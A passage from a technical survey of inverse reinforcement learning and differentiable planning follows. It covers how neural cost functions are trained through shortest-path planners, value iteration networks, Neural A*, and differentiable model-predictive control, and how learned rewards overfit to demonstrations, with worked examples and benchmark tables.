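| 1 | −0.100 | −0.100 | −0.450 |
| 5 | −0.336 | −0.270 | −0.332 |
| 10 | −0.446 | −0.290 | −0.277 |
| 20 | −0.494 | −0.262 | −0.253 |
| Solved | −0.500 | −0.250 | −0.250 |

With few steps, the implicit derivative is further from −0.25 than the unrolled one, and it is also wrong for the plan the planner returned. After more than eight steps, the implicit derivative is closer to −0.25 than the unrolled one.

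For a plan with D numbers, the single number ∂F/∂u becomes a D × D matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. Inverting it takes computation proportional to D³. *Differentiable Implicit Layers* (Look, Doneva and colleagues, 2020) avoids the inversion with the conjugate gradient method, which solves the equation by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without ever building the matrix. Without rounding errors, the method needs at most D multiplications.

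They tested this on a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. The learner trained on 100 expert trajectories of 40 steps each, without the expert's commands. The learner and the expert both planned by random shooting, which tries many random command sequences and keeps the best. The learner's average cost was 13.7, against 9.2 for the expert and 14.6 for behaviour cloning. When the starting positions varied more, the learner's cost rose to 14.7 and behaviour cloning's rose to 18.4.

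This is weak evidence for neural costs, because the cost was the distance to a target state and training only had to find that target. Random shooting also rarely finds the exact minimum. Look and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't apply when the solution is incorrect, but report that preliminary tests suggested a generous tolerance for such errors.

### Smoothing a discrete planner

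Shortest-path planners choose from a finite set of routes, so small changes in cost usually have no effect and occasionally switch the whole route. *Contrastive Diffusion Guidance for Spatial Inverse Problems* (2025) calls A* inherently non-differentiable for this reason. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers*, explain more precisely that the derivative exists almost everywhere but is zero, so it gives gradient descent no direction.

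Their solution is to run the planner a second time, with costs that the loss has pushed towards a better answer:

1. Plan with the costs w to get a route y, a list of ones and zeros for the cells it uses.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to y.
3. Plan again with the costs w + λ · dL/dy to get a second route, y_λ.
4. Return (y_λ − y)/λ as the gradient for the costs.

Suppose route A costs 3 and route B costs 4, so the planner returns A, but the expert took B. The loss counts the entries of y that differ from the expert's, so its derivative is +1 for A and −1 for B. With λ = 2, adding λ times this derivative to the costs gives 5 and 2, and the planner returns B. The gradient with respect to the costs is then −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, so a descent step of size 1 changes the original costs to 3.5 each. With λ = 0.25, the new costs are 3.25 and 3.75, the planner still returns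 A, and the gradient is zero.

So λ has to be large enough to change the route. Vlastelica and colleagues prove that step 4 is the exact gradient of a continuous function that interpolates between the jumps in the loss. With a larger λ, this function has a useful slope in more places but follows the true loss less closely. They used values of about 10 to 20 and found that the exact choice made little difference.

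If λ is large enough that the second route matches the expert's, the gradient is the expert's visits minus the planner's, divided by λ. *TravSUITE* gets the same update, apart from the scale, by subtracting the visits on one planned path from those on the driver's path.

The backward pass calls an ordinary planner once more and needs no stored search steps. But the method assumes that the planner finds the exact minimum of a linear cost, and an approximate planner breaks some of its guarantees.

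Vlastelica and colleagues tested the method on terrain maps from the video game Warcraft II. A convolutional network assigned a cost to each tile from an image of the map, and Dijkstra's algorithm found the lowest-cost path from the top left to the bottom right. For each map size, there were 10,000 training maps labelled with the true lowest-cost path. The table compares how often this method and ResNet18, an ordinary image network that outputs the path directly, predicted an optimal path on new maps.

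| Map | With Dijkstra inside | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 96.0% | 23.0% |
| 18 × 18 | 94.4% | 0.7% |
| 24 × 24 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| 30 × 30 | 94.0% | 0.0% |

ResNet18 got at least 95% of the training maps right, so it had memorised them. The network with Dijkstra inside could fit the 10,000 paths only by assigning costs to individual tiles, which gave it much less scope to memorise. These conditions were clean, though, because the expert never made a mistake and every path ran between the same two corners.

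### Value iteration networks

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that value iteration on a grid has the same structure as a convolutional network. Their value iteration network (VIN) works like this:

1. A convolutional network turns a picture of the map into a reward image.
2. A convolutional layer computes the Q-values, with one channel for each action. Its 3×3 filters take the place of the discounted transition probabilities.
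3. The largest Q-value in each cell becomes that cell's new value.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat K times with the same weights.
5. A final layer turns the Q-values at the agent's position into action probabilities.

Training compares these probabilities with the expert's actions and adjusts the reward image, the filters and the final layer together. The planner is unrolled for K rounds, and each round carries information only one cell further, so K has to grow with the size of the map.

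Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on the optimal actions for random obstacle maps. The table shows how often each network reached the goal on new maps without hitting anything.

| Map | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network predicted single actions slightly better than the VIN, with an error of 0.09 against 0.11, but it reached the goal much less often. Tamar and colleagues explain that the VIN makes its mistakes on less important parts of the route.

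They also trained a VIN on overhead photographs of Mars, divided into a 16 × 16 grid in which slopes of 10° or more counted as obstacles. The VIN learned from example paths, without elevation data or obstacle labels, and succeeded in 84.8% of trials. A planner with a separate obstacle detector, trained on the true labels for every cell, succeeded in 90.3%.

The unrolled design can run out of memory on larger maps. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, replaced unrolling with implicit differentiation. Once value iteration has converged, another round leaves the values unchanged, and this condition serves as F = 0. They tested the method on VINs and on gated planners, which replace the maximum in step 3 with a learned recurrent unit. The unrolled gated planner exceeded 11 GB of memory on 27 × 27 maps with 80 rounds,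 while the implicit version worked almost perfectly on 49 × 49 maps. About 15 rounds of the backward calculation were enough for every map size.

As in the scalar example, stopping early, here after only ten planning rounds, reduced the implicit version's performance more than the unrolled version's. Implicit differentiation also didn't help the plain VIN. On a planning task for a two-joint arm, the implicit VIN succeeded in 80.5% of trials on 18 × 18 maps and 56.3% on 36 × 36 maps, compared with 89.7% and 74.8% for the unrolled VIN.

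In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the unrolled network much deeper. They report that ordinary VINs struggle with 100 × 100 mazes, which can take thousands of planning steps. Their version also lets the transitions vary across the map.

### Neural A*

Value iteration updates every cell in every round, while A\* explores only the cells that look promising. At each step it picks the candidate with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. *Path Planning using Neural A\* Search* (Yonetani, Taniai and colleagues, 2020) made this choice trainable. Neural A\* picks one cell at each step of the search, but the backward pass uses the derivative of a softmax, as if it had picked a blend of all the candidates.

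Its loss compares the demonstrated path with every cell the search explored, including those off the final path. Training therefore penalises the network for missing the demonstrated path and for searching elsewhere. Yonetani and colleagues also block some of the gradients, including the one through the accumulated cost g, because the full calculation ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics card. The resulting gradient is approximate and ignores how the cost of one cell affects choices much later in the search.

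They compared Neural A* with VINs, gated planners, maximum margin planning with a linear cost on pretrained image features, and the smoothing method of Vlastelica and colleagues. The first three columns show the percentage of paths on new maps that were optimal. The last column shows the distance between predicted and real pedestrian paths, so lower is better. It was measured on drone videos of places not in the training data.

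| Method | Obstacle maps, 32 × 32 | Tiled maps, 64 × 64 | City maps, 64 × 64 | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 24.7 | 52.7 | 70.4 | 900.6 |
| Gated planner | 71.0 | 68.2 | 68.9 | 900.6 |
| Maximum margin, linear cost | 81.6 | 44.8 | 66.4 | 130.3 |
| Smoothed A* | 62.7 | 31.2 | 54.4 | 134.3 |
| Neural A* | 87.7 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 37.4 |

The gated planner beat Neural A* on the tiled maps, but it failed to find a valid path in almost a fifth of cases, whereas a search always finds one if one exists. The linear cost did better than smoothed A* in all four columns.

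The comparison is unfair to smoothing, though. Yonetani and colleagues used the same loss for both methods, so they applied smoothing to the set of explored cells. Vlastelica and colleagues' proof requires an output that minimises a linear cost, which is true of the cheapest path but not of the set of explored cells. The starting points and goals also varied, unlike in the Warcraft maps, and Yonetani and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

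Several later systems build on Neural A*. *Trailblazer* (2025) uses it to train cost maps for long off-road routes, with the same loss on explored cells. *SuReNav* (2026) divides the map into irregular patches instead of square cells and runs a differentiable A* on the graph of neighbouring patches. It learns from human paths the cost of relaxing a restriction when no route satisfies every restriction. *DAA* (2025) points out that people's hand-drawn paths are not always the shortest and may not be smooth, so a planner that seeks only the shortest path may model them poorly.

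### What the loss assumes about mistakes

The maximum-entropy likelihood measures how probable the demonstrations are under the learned cost, while the plan loss measures only how far the best plan is from them, a difference that matters when experts are inconsistent.

Suppose the expert in the scalar example chooses −0.6 half the time and −1 the other half. The average squared error is smallest for a plan of −0.8, so q is again 4 and the spread has no effect. Under the maximum-entropy model, choices follow a bell curve centred on −q/(1 + q) with variance 1/(2β(1 + q)), where β is a factor that multiplies both cost terms. The expert's variance is 0.04, so the best fit is q = 4 and β = 2.5. Maximizing the likelihood therefore uses the spread of the expert's choices to find the scale, which the plan loss can't determine. An engineer needs this scale to add another cost later, such as one for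 fuel.

Squared error also treats a 30 cm deviation the same on an open field and on a narrow bridge. The maximum-entropy model assigns lower probability to deviations with a higher cost, so it can learn from drivers' precision on the bridge that the edges are dangerous.

If drivers pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, the path with the smallest average squared error goes through the tree. A loss that counts cells avoids this, but it still favours a single route. Yonetani and colleagues found that Neural A* sometimes failed to predict pedestrians' paths when there were several routes to the destination, and suggested a model that samples from several paths.

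Training with the plan loss can also stop too early. In the example with routes A and B, the loss is zero as soon as B's cost is slightly lower than A's, say 3.49 against 3.51. At those costs, the maximum-entropy model would give B a probability of only 50.5%, so if the expert always took B, maximum-entropy training would continue to widen the gap.

On a grid, the two approaches are more similar than they look. In a deterministic environment, the visitation counts in the likelihood gradient are the derivative of the start state's soft value, while the plan loss uses the derivative of the plan. A VIN falls in between because it maximises the likelihood of the expert's next action, but the maximum in its planner treats all the expert's later actions as optimal.

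### Rewards that depend on their planner

Tamar and colleagues note that the rewards and transitions inside a VIN are "not necessarily the true rewards and transitions in the task". Training constrains the reward image only through its effect on the predicted actions. For example, doubling the whole image and halving the weights of the final layer leaves every prediction unchanged. Even so, the reward image they plotted for one grid looked sensible, with strongly negative values at obstacles, positive values at the goal and slightly negative values elsewhere.

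The filters create a bigger problem because, as *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) points out, a convolution uses the same transition probabilities everywhere. The planner therefore models "move east" as succeeding even when there is a wall to the east. Tamar and colleagues observe that their network still planned successfully by shaping the reward to compensate. The strongly negative reward at a wall thus reflects that the agent can't pass through it. A drone that could fly over the wall would still avoid it under this reward, even if the expert had nothing against being there.

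The compensation doesn't always work. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) also says that allowing every action in every state is a problem. A VIN trained for *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) often got stuck at a local optimum of its value function and stopped moving.

The costs in Neural A* depend even more on the search that uses them. The encoder receives the start and goal along with the map, so the same cell can have different costs on different trips. Without the start and goal as inputs, the share of optimal paths on the 32 × 32 maps fell from 87.7% to 67.0%. In one example, the entrance to a U-shaped dead end has a high cost when the goal is beyond it and a low cost when the goal is inside. The loss penalises the search steps that A* would waste in the dead end, so the high cost reflects those steps as well as any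 preference of the expert. A planner that doesn't search this way doesn't need that part of the cost.

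## Neural costs inside model-predictive control

Model-predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of commands with a model of the machine, carries out the first command, and then plans again from the new state. States and commands can be continuous rather than laid out on a grid, and the plan usually has a useful derivative with respect to the cost. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Jimenez et al., 2018) computes this derivative by solving one extra problem of a kind the planner already solves. An MPC controller can then be a layer in a larger network that learns from demonstrations.

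### From controller to trainable layer

The planner is an iterative version of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which guided cost learning also uses to improve its controller. Planning and learning go like this:

1. Guess a sequence of commands and simulate the trajectory it produces.
2. Near that trajectory, approximate the dynamics with a linear model F and the cost with a quadratic whose second derivatives are H.
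3. Solve this simpler problem exactly with LQR, and repeat from step 2 until the plan stops changing.
4. Compute ∇ℓ, the derivative of the imitation loss with respect to the finished plan.
5. Solve one more LQR problem, with the final H and F and with ∇ℓ as a linear cost:

d = argmin Σ_t [½ d_tᵀ H_t d_t + ∇ℓ_tᵀ d_t]

6. Use d and the chain rule to get the gradient for each parameter of the cost or dynamics.

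In step 5, d starts from a zero state and follows the linear dynamics F. It is how much the plan would shift if the loss's gradient were an extra term in the cost.

The earlier scalar example, with cost q(1 + u)² + u², is a one-step version of this problem. A robot starts at position 1, the command u moves it to 1 + u, and the cost penalises both its distance from zero and the size of the command. At q = 1 the plan is −0.5, the expert chose −0.8, and the slope of the loss is 0.3. The cost's second derivative is 4, so step 5 minimises ½ · 4d² + 0.3d, which gives d = −0.075. Raising q by one unit raises the slope of the cost at the plan by 2(1 + u) = 1, so the gradient for q is −0.075 × 1 = −0.075, which matches the result from implicit differentiation.

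Step 5 takes little computation because it can reuse matrices from the planner's last iteration. But it is a form of implicit differentiation, so it too is valid only once the plan has converged. Amos and colleagues warn that planners often fail to converge when the dynamics model is a neural network.

### What the network computes

Researchers can put the learning in three different places:

- **Learned weights.** An engineer writes the cost, such as a weighted distance to a goal, and training finds one set of weights for every situation.
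- **Predicted weights.** A network looks at the situation and outputs the weights. A car could then give more weight to clearance beside a school than on a motorway.
- **Neural cost.** The network takes a state and returns its cost, and the planner has to minimise the network's output.

When only the weights are learned or predicted, the planner always gets a cost function of a known shape. If the cost is quadratic with positive weights and the dynamics are linear, the planning problem has a unique minimum. A neural cost can represent preferences that nobody wrote down, but it doesn't guarantee a unique minimum.

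A neural cost also needs suitable derivatives. A ReLU network with a linear output is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and it adds nothing to H. The squared output in guided cost learning avoids this. *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (Jin, Mou and Pappas, 2021) requires every function in the controller to be three times continuously differentiable, which rules out plain ReLU networks.

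Much of the work on trainable MPC involves learning only a few parameters. The table lists what was unknown in four projects, including *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control* (East, Gallieri and colleagues, 2020) and *GAN-MPC* (Burnwal, Santara and colleagues, 2023).

| Test | Learned in the cost | Learned in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Amos and colleagues, linear system | Nothing | 18 matrix entries |
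| Amos and colleagues, pendulum | Weights and goal state | Mass, length, gravity |
| Amos and colleagues, cart-pole | Weights and goal state | Two masses, length, gravity |
| East and colleagues, mass on a spring | Nothing | 4 matrix entries |
| East and colleagues, line of vehicles | 28 weights | Nothing |
| Jin, Mou and Pappas, four simulated machines | Weights on the distance to a goal | Physical constants such as mass and length |
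| Burnwal and colleagues, three control tasks | A neural network and its weight against a hand-written cost | A neural network |

Only the last row uses a neural cost. The others learn weights or have no unknown cost, although their methods would work with a suitable network. None of the four uses predicted weights. Off-road cost-map methods are the most similar, but they train on visit counts.

### Tests with a few unknown numbers

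On the pendulum and cart-pole, Amos and colleagues trained a learner on an MPC expert's commands. They tested three versions, with unknown dynamics, an unknown cost, or both. The cost was the squared distance to a goal state, with a weight on each variable. Learning the weights and the goal together was unstable, so they alternated between them every ten epochs.

In nearly every case, the MPC learner imitated the expert better than a recurrent network trained on the same data, and it often recovered the expert's true parameters. But the learner was given the expert's equations and had to learn only a few constants, while the recurrent network had to learn everything from the data. The result shows that having the right structure greatly reduces the data needed, but it provides little evidence that the method could learn a cost whose form is unknown.

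Another weakness of MPC is that a short plan ignores what happens after it ends. East and colleagues address this by adding a terminal cost, equal to the lowest possible cost from the last state onwards if there were no constraints. For linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, this comes from solving a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, and they differentiate the solution so that training can backpropagate through it.

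The larger test was a simulated line of ten vehicles that had to settle 30 m apart and never come closer than 10 m. Training adjusted 28 weights, 18 on the vehicles' relative positions and speeds and 10 on their accelerations. The learned controllers kept the safe distance and reached the right spacing at every planning horizon, from 5 to 20 steps, but the learned weights generally didn't converge to the true ones.

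That isn't necessarily a failure, because the scale of the weights, among other things, doesn't affect the driving. Jin, Mou and Pappas fix the scale by setting the weight on the commands to one. The vehicle test was also favourable because the learner had the exact dynamics.

### A neural cost for a different body

Burnwal and colleagues wanted a robot to imitate an expert with different dynamics. A robot with a heavier torso than the expert's needs more force to make the same movement, so it should not copy the expert's commands. Their method, GAN-MPC, compares only the states that the robot and the expert pass through. It trains a recurrent classifier against the controller, as in a GAN, and this adversarial training updates only the controller's terminal cost, which is a neural network.

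The experiments covered balancing a pole, swinging up a pendulum and making a simulated cheetah run. The imitator cheetahs had different torso masses, and some had a broken front or back ankle. Each method had 50 expert trajectories, and the MPC learners also had up to 5,000 practice steps on the two simpler tasks and 10,000 on the cheetah.

GAN-MPC matched or beat behaviour cloning and two other MPC methods in most settings, although it did worse as the learner's body became less like the expert's. A cheetah with a broken front ankle still pushed off from its back foot like the expert, but it learned to land on its back foot, on both feet or in a crouch.

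The two MPC baselines used the same kind of neural terminal cost, but trained it to minimise the squared distance from the expert's trajectories. This loss comes from an earlier indoor navigation system by Xiao and colleagues, which used an attention network as its terminal cost. The comparison therefore supports training the cost with the classifier, but doesn't show how much the neural cost itself contributed.

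Besides the learned cost, the controller used a hand-written cost, a network that predicted the expert's next state as a target, and a behaviour-cloning policy that supplied the planner's first guess. A fairer test of the learned cost would freeze it and use it in a new controller without the cloned policy.

### Several minima

Burnwal and colleagues needed a good first guess because their planner follows the local shape of the cost and can stop at the wrong minimum. This can also corrupt learning. Suppose the planner minimises

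C(u) = (u² − 1)² + θu

and always starts from u = 1. At θ = 0, the plans −1 and 1 are equally good. If the expert chose −1, the cost already explains that choice perfectly, but the planner returns 1, so the loss is large.

The derivative describes only how the minimum near 1 moves. Raising θ moves it to the left, so training raises θ until that minimum disappears at about θ = 1.54. The planner then jumps to −1.15, which is too far left, and training lowers θ again. The minimum on the right reappears and the planner jumps back to it. Training never converges, although its starting value was fine. Starting the planner from several guesses, or from the demonstration, would help.

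Learning can be non-convex even when the planning problem is convex. In Amos and colleagues' linear test, the quadratic cost was known, and the learner had to infer the dynamics from the expert's plans. Four of eight random starts reached the true dynamics, and the other four got stuck at a local minimum of the imitation loss.

### Limits that block the gradient

Machines have limits on their commands, such as a motor's maximum torque. If a planned command is at its limit, a small change in the cost usually leaves it there. Amos and colleagues therefore set that command's part of d to zero in step 5, which is the correct derivative but can stop learning.

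Suppose the planner chooses a command u, no greater than 1, to minimise (u − θ)², where θ is learned. The expert chose 0.5 and training starts at θ = 2. The planner chooses 1, which is too high by 0.5, but changing θ slightly doesn't change that choice, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero. In a longer plan, commands that aren't at their limits can still provide a nonzero gradient.

Jin, Mou and Pappas replace each limit with a logarithmic barrier, a cost that rises without bound as the plan approaches the limit. Here the barrier is −γ ln(1 − u), where γ sets its strength.

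| | Plan at θ = 2 | Derivative with respect to θ |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 1 | 0 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.044 |
| No limit | 2 | 1 |

The barrier keeps the plan strictly inside the limit and lets some gradient through. A stronger barrier lets more gradient through but moves the plan further from the true solution. Jin, Mou and Pappas prove that the plan and its derivative both approach the exact ones as γ goes to zero, under conditions that guarantee the exact derivative exists. In this example, the gradient therefore vanishes again as γ goes to zero.

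Limits on states may also leave a half-trained controller with no plan that satisfies them. East and colleagues allow violations but penalize them heavily, so that the planning problem always has a solution. If the penalty is large enough, the plan still satisfies the limits exactly whenever possible.

### Costs that compensate for a wrong model

If the dynamics model is wrong, training can compensate by learning the wrong cost. In the one-step robot example, the expert's true weight is q = 4 and its command is −0.8. Suppose the learner wrongly believes that commands have only half their real effect, so it minimises q(1 + 0.5u)² + u². It then matches the expert's command exactly by learning q ≈ 2.67. More demonstrations from other starting positions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both commands scale in proportion to the starting distance. If an engineer later corrects the dynamics model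 but keeps the learned cost, the command changes to −0.73.

Amos and colleagues observed a related effect in the dynamics parameters. Their expert controlled a pendulum with damping and a wind-like force, and the learner's model included neither. Fitting the model to the observed movements gave slightly better predictions of the next state, but fitting it to the expert's commands gave better imitation. The parameters that worked best in the controller were therefore not the ones that described the pendulum most accurately. The cost was fixed in this test, so the result doesn't show how much model error a learned cost would compensate for.

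### Accurate values with inaccurate gradients

A learned reward can closely match the true reward everywhere and still mislead an optimiser. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a reward changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. MPC depends on slopes because the planner searches for the point where they cancel out.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) measured the effect of this kind of error. Their method uses similar optimality conditions, though it isn't MPC. It normally takes the expert's reward as given and infers an unknown constraint. If the expert stops where the reward is still rising, a constraint must be holding it back, and the constraint's strength must balance the reward's slope. If a learned reward is wrongly flat there, the constraint seems unnecessary.

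They replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to match either the reward's values alone or both its values and its gradients. They then used the inferred constraint to train a policy and counted how many of 1,000 steps violated the real constraint. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Robot and limit | Known reward | Network, values only | Network, values and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
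| Ant, forward speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

The network trained on values alone led to more violations than the known reward on all five tasks. Matching the gradients reduced violations on every task, most clearly on HalfCheetah, though runs varied a lot. It removed all the extra violations on HalfCheetah and the first Ant task, but only some of them on the other three. The policies' average return also fell on three tasks.

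In these tests, Zhang, Chou and Chiu also use the learned reward to infer which behaviour is probably forbidden. They simulate small variations of the expert's behaviour and flag any that earn more reward. Errors in the reward's values could therefore cause violations too, but the two networks differed only in whether their training included gradients.

Gradient matching requires the true reward's gradient at each training point. Demonstrations provide neither that gradient nor the reward's value, so IRL can't simply adopt gradient matching as a remedy.

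## Overfitting to the demonstrations

Demonstrations record what an expert did, but not the reward the expert received. A network with enough capacity can fit the demonstrations by giving a high reward to the exact states the expert passed through and a low reward everywhere else. The policy trained alongside this reward may imitate the expert perfectly, but the reward gives no useful guidance to a new policy that starts in a different state.

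### Why memorised paths score well

The maximum-entropy gradient raises rewards wherever the demonstrations go more often than the policy, so marking the demonstrated states fits it very well.

Suppose there are three equally good routes to a goal, and the only demonstration follows route A. One candidate reward depends on the distance to the goal, so all three routes earn the same total. Under this reward, A has a probability of 1/3 and a log-likelihood of −1.10. Another candidate gives extra reward to the states on route A, which adds 3 to A's total. A's probability is then e³/(e³ + 2) = 0.91, and the log-likelihood rises to −0.09. The second reward has the higher likelihood even though the expert may have picked A by chance. Z is exact in this example, so better sampling wouldn't prevent this.

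If the expert had taken each route equally often, the second reward's average log-likelihood would be −2.09, and the distance-based reward would have a higher likelihood. But a flexible network could then assign a higher reward to the states on all three routes. If these are the only routes, that reward has the same likelihood as the distance-based one, but it is still constant over the rest of the map.

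### A goal in the middle of a plane

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, plotted the rewards that several methods learned on a simple task. A point had five steps to reach a goal at the centre of a plane, and the methods were given one demonstration from each of the four corners. AIRL's reward looked like an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and low elsewhere. Their own method, BC-IRL, evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. Its reward rose smoothly towards the goal from every direction.

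They then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it for 5 million steps. The table shows the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode. The new starting positions did not overlap with the original ones.

| Reward learned by | Policy trained alongside | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
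| f-IRL (matches the expert's distribution of states) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with exact Z | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

AIRL and f-IRL did well from familiar starts and poorly from new ones, which is the pattern memorisation would produce. The other two maximum-entropy methods didn't show this pattern. The exact version was almost as inaccurate from the original starts as from the new ones, and guided cost learning failed from both, much as its pouring cost did when the researchers reoptimised it. Each method had only three runs, and AIRL's standard error from the new starts was 0.78, so only f-IRL's drop is clear.

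Szot and colleagues also trained a policy on AIRL's reward for three times as long, and its squared distance fell to 0.08. All four arms of the X meet at the goal, so the memorised reward peaked in roughly the right place. It didn't guide the policy there, but a policy that explores for long enough eventually reaches the peak. This works on a small plane but would take far longer for an arm with seven joints.

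In a harder version, where an obstacle blocked the way to the goal, BC-IRL's advantage over exact maximum-entropy IRL almost disappeared. From new starting points, its squared distance was 0.79, against 0.83 for exact maximum-entropy IRL. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal worked better than the reward BC-IRL learned.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

BC-IRL repeats four steps:

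1. Run the current policy and score the states it visits with the reward network.
2. Use those scores to improve the policy with one update of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. In the demonstrated states, measure the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's.
4. Backpropagate that error through the policy update and into the reward network.

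If θ′ stands for the policy's weights after the update and ψ for the reward network's weights, the gradient is

∂L/∂ψ = ∂L/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂ψ

This is the same idea as differentiating through a planner, with a policy update in place of the planner.

Suppose an agent at position 0 moves by θ plus a little noise, and its reward at the new position x is ψx. A policy-gradient step of size 0.5 changes θ by 0.5ψ on average. With θ = 0 and ψ = 0.4, the updated policy moves by 0.2. The expert moves by 1, so the squared error is 0.64. Its derivative with respect to ψ is 2 × (−0.8) × 0.5 = −0.8, so training increases ψ and makes the reward steeper. A reward with a narrow peak at 1 and no slope near 0 would leave θ at 0 and the squared error at 1.

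When the policy reaches 1, where the expert stopped, any remaining slope in the reward would push it further, so training flattens the reward there. A network can do this while keeping the slope it learned at points near 0, which produces a reward that peaks at 1.

The main robot test used a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints, which had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a 20 cm cube. Szot and colleagues then widened the cube to up to 55 cm, about 21 times the original volume. The table gives success rates.

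| | 25 cm cube | 40 cm cube | 55 cm cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy on BC-IRL's reward | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| New policy on AIRL's reward | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL's original policy | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL's original policy | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Behaviour cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| GAIL | 88% | 58% | 37% |

When the test excluded the training region, so that every start and goal was new, the rates for the largest cube were 78% with BC-IRL's reward and 34% with AIRL's.

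The new policies were trained with the new goals, while the policies in the bottom four rows were not. This advantage is fair, since being able to train without an expert is one reason to learn a reward. But with the largest cube, training on AIRL's reward produced a policy slightly worse than AIRL's original one.

In the other robot task, three fingers each had to reach their own target, and BC-IRL and AIRL learned their rewards from a single demonstration. From the most widely spread starts, the final error was 0.006 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.012 with AIRL's. The errors in the original setting were 0.002 and 0.007, so both grew by about the same amount. This task shows that BC-IRL fits the demonstration more accurately, but not that its reward generalises better.

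BC-IRL's main limitation is that it has to differentiate through the policy update. This rules out algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which often need less experience in the environment than PPO but don't use the reward directly in the policy update. Szot and colleagues take only one policy step per reward update because differentiating through more is slower. Training also depends heavily on the policy's learning rate. At 0.001, success on the original Fetch task was at least 97% for three of the four reward learning rates they tried, but at 0.01 it was between 11% and 59%. A version with a model-predictive controller instead of PPO worked on the open plane but failed with the obstacle, even though it had a perfect model of the dynamics.

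### Cues unrelated to the task

Images give a network many more ways to recognise a demonstration. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes how this goes wrong in GAIL. Early in training, the classifier can distinguish the expert from the learner by their behaviour or by an incidental difference such as image brightness. As the learner improves, its behaviour becomes more like the expert's, and the classifier relies more on the incidental difference. A robot can't change the brightness by moving differently, so the reward stops being useful.

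Żołna and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block. The learner had 100 human demonstrations and earned one point for each step in which the task was solved, up to 200. A version of GAIL that ends each attempt once it looks successful scored about 165. When the researchers added two blocks that played no part in the task, the score fell to about 30. In Objectworld, irrelevant colours had caused only slight overfitting.

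The classifier had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. When the researchers showed it 25 new demonstrations, it labelled them as the learner's attempts. To check that this memorisation caused the failure, the researchers started the learner's training attempts from the same positions as the demonstrations, so that the classifier could no longer use starting positions to tell the expert from the learner. The learner then did much better, even though its test episodes still started from random positions.

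Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. Neither the expert nor the learner has done anything yet, so only irrelevant details can distinguish the expert's frames from the learner's. Whenever the classifier labels at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its loss on them, which makes the classifier unlearn those details. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks. It also solved a version in which the expert's gripper was a different colour.

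TRAIL still needed random changes to the images' brightness, contrast and cropping. Without them, it scored about 10 with the extra blocks. An engineer must also know which frames contain no information about the task. These scores are for policies trained alongside the classifier, not for new ones.

Another test shows how misleading such scores can be. Żołna and colleagues replaced the classifier with a fixed rule that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame 0. This rule contains no information about how well the learner is doing, but the learner still got about half of TRAIL's score on the plain lifting task. It was probably able to learn because its training data included the demonstrations.

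### Rewards that fit every expert

The experts' own habits can also mislead a network. If most of the demonstrations come from a driver who likes one particular road, the network may learn to reward that road. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep each expert's demonstrations separate and assume that the experts share a goal but differ in their preferences. They then penalise a reward that fits some experts better than others. (*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) had already applied this principle to imitation.)

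In its simplest form, the penalty for expert e is

penalty_e = [d/dw L_e(w · r)]², evaluated at w = 1

where L_e is the log-likelihood of that expert's demonstrations after multiplying the whole reward r by w. If the reward suits the expert, making it slightly stronger or weaker shouldn't improve the fit. In the maximum-entropy model, this derivative is the average total reward of the expert's demonstrations minus the model's expected total reward.

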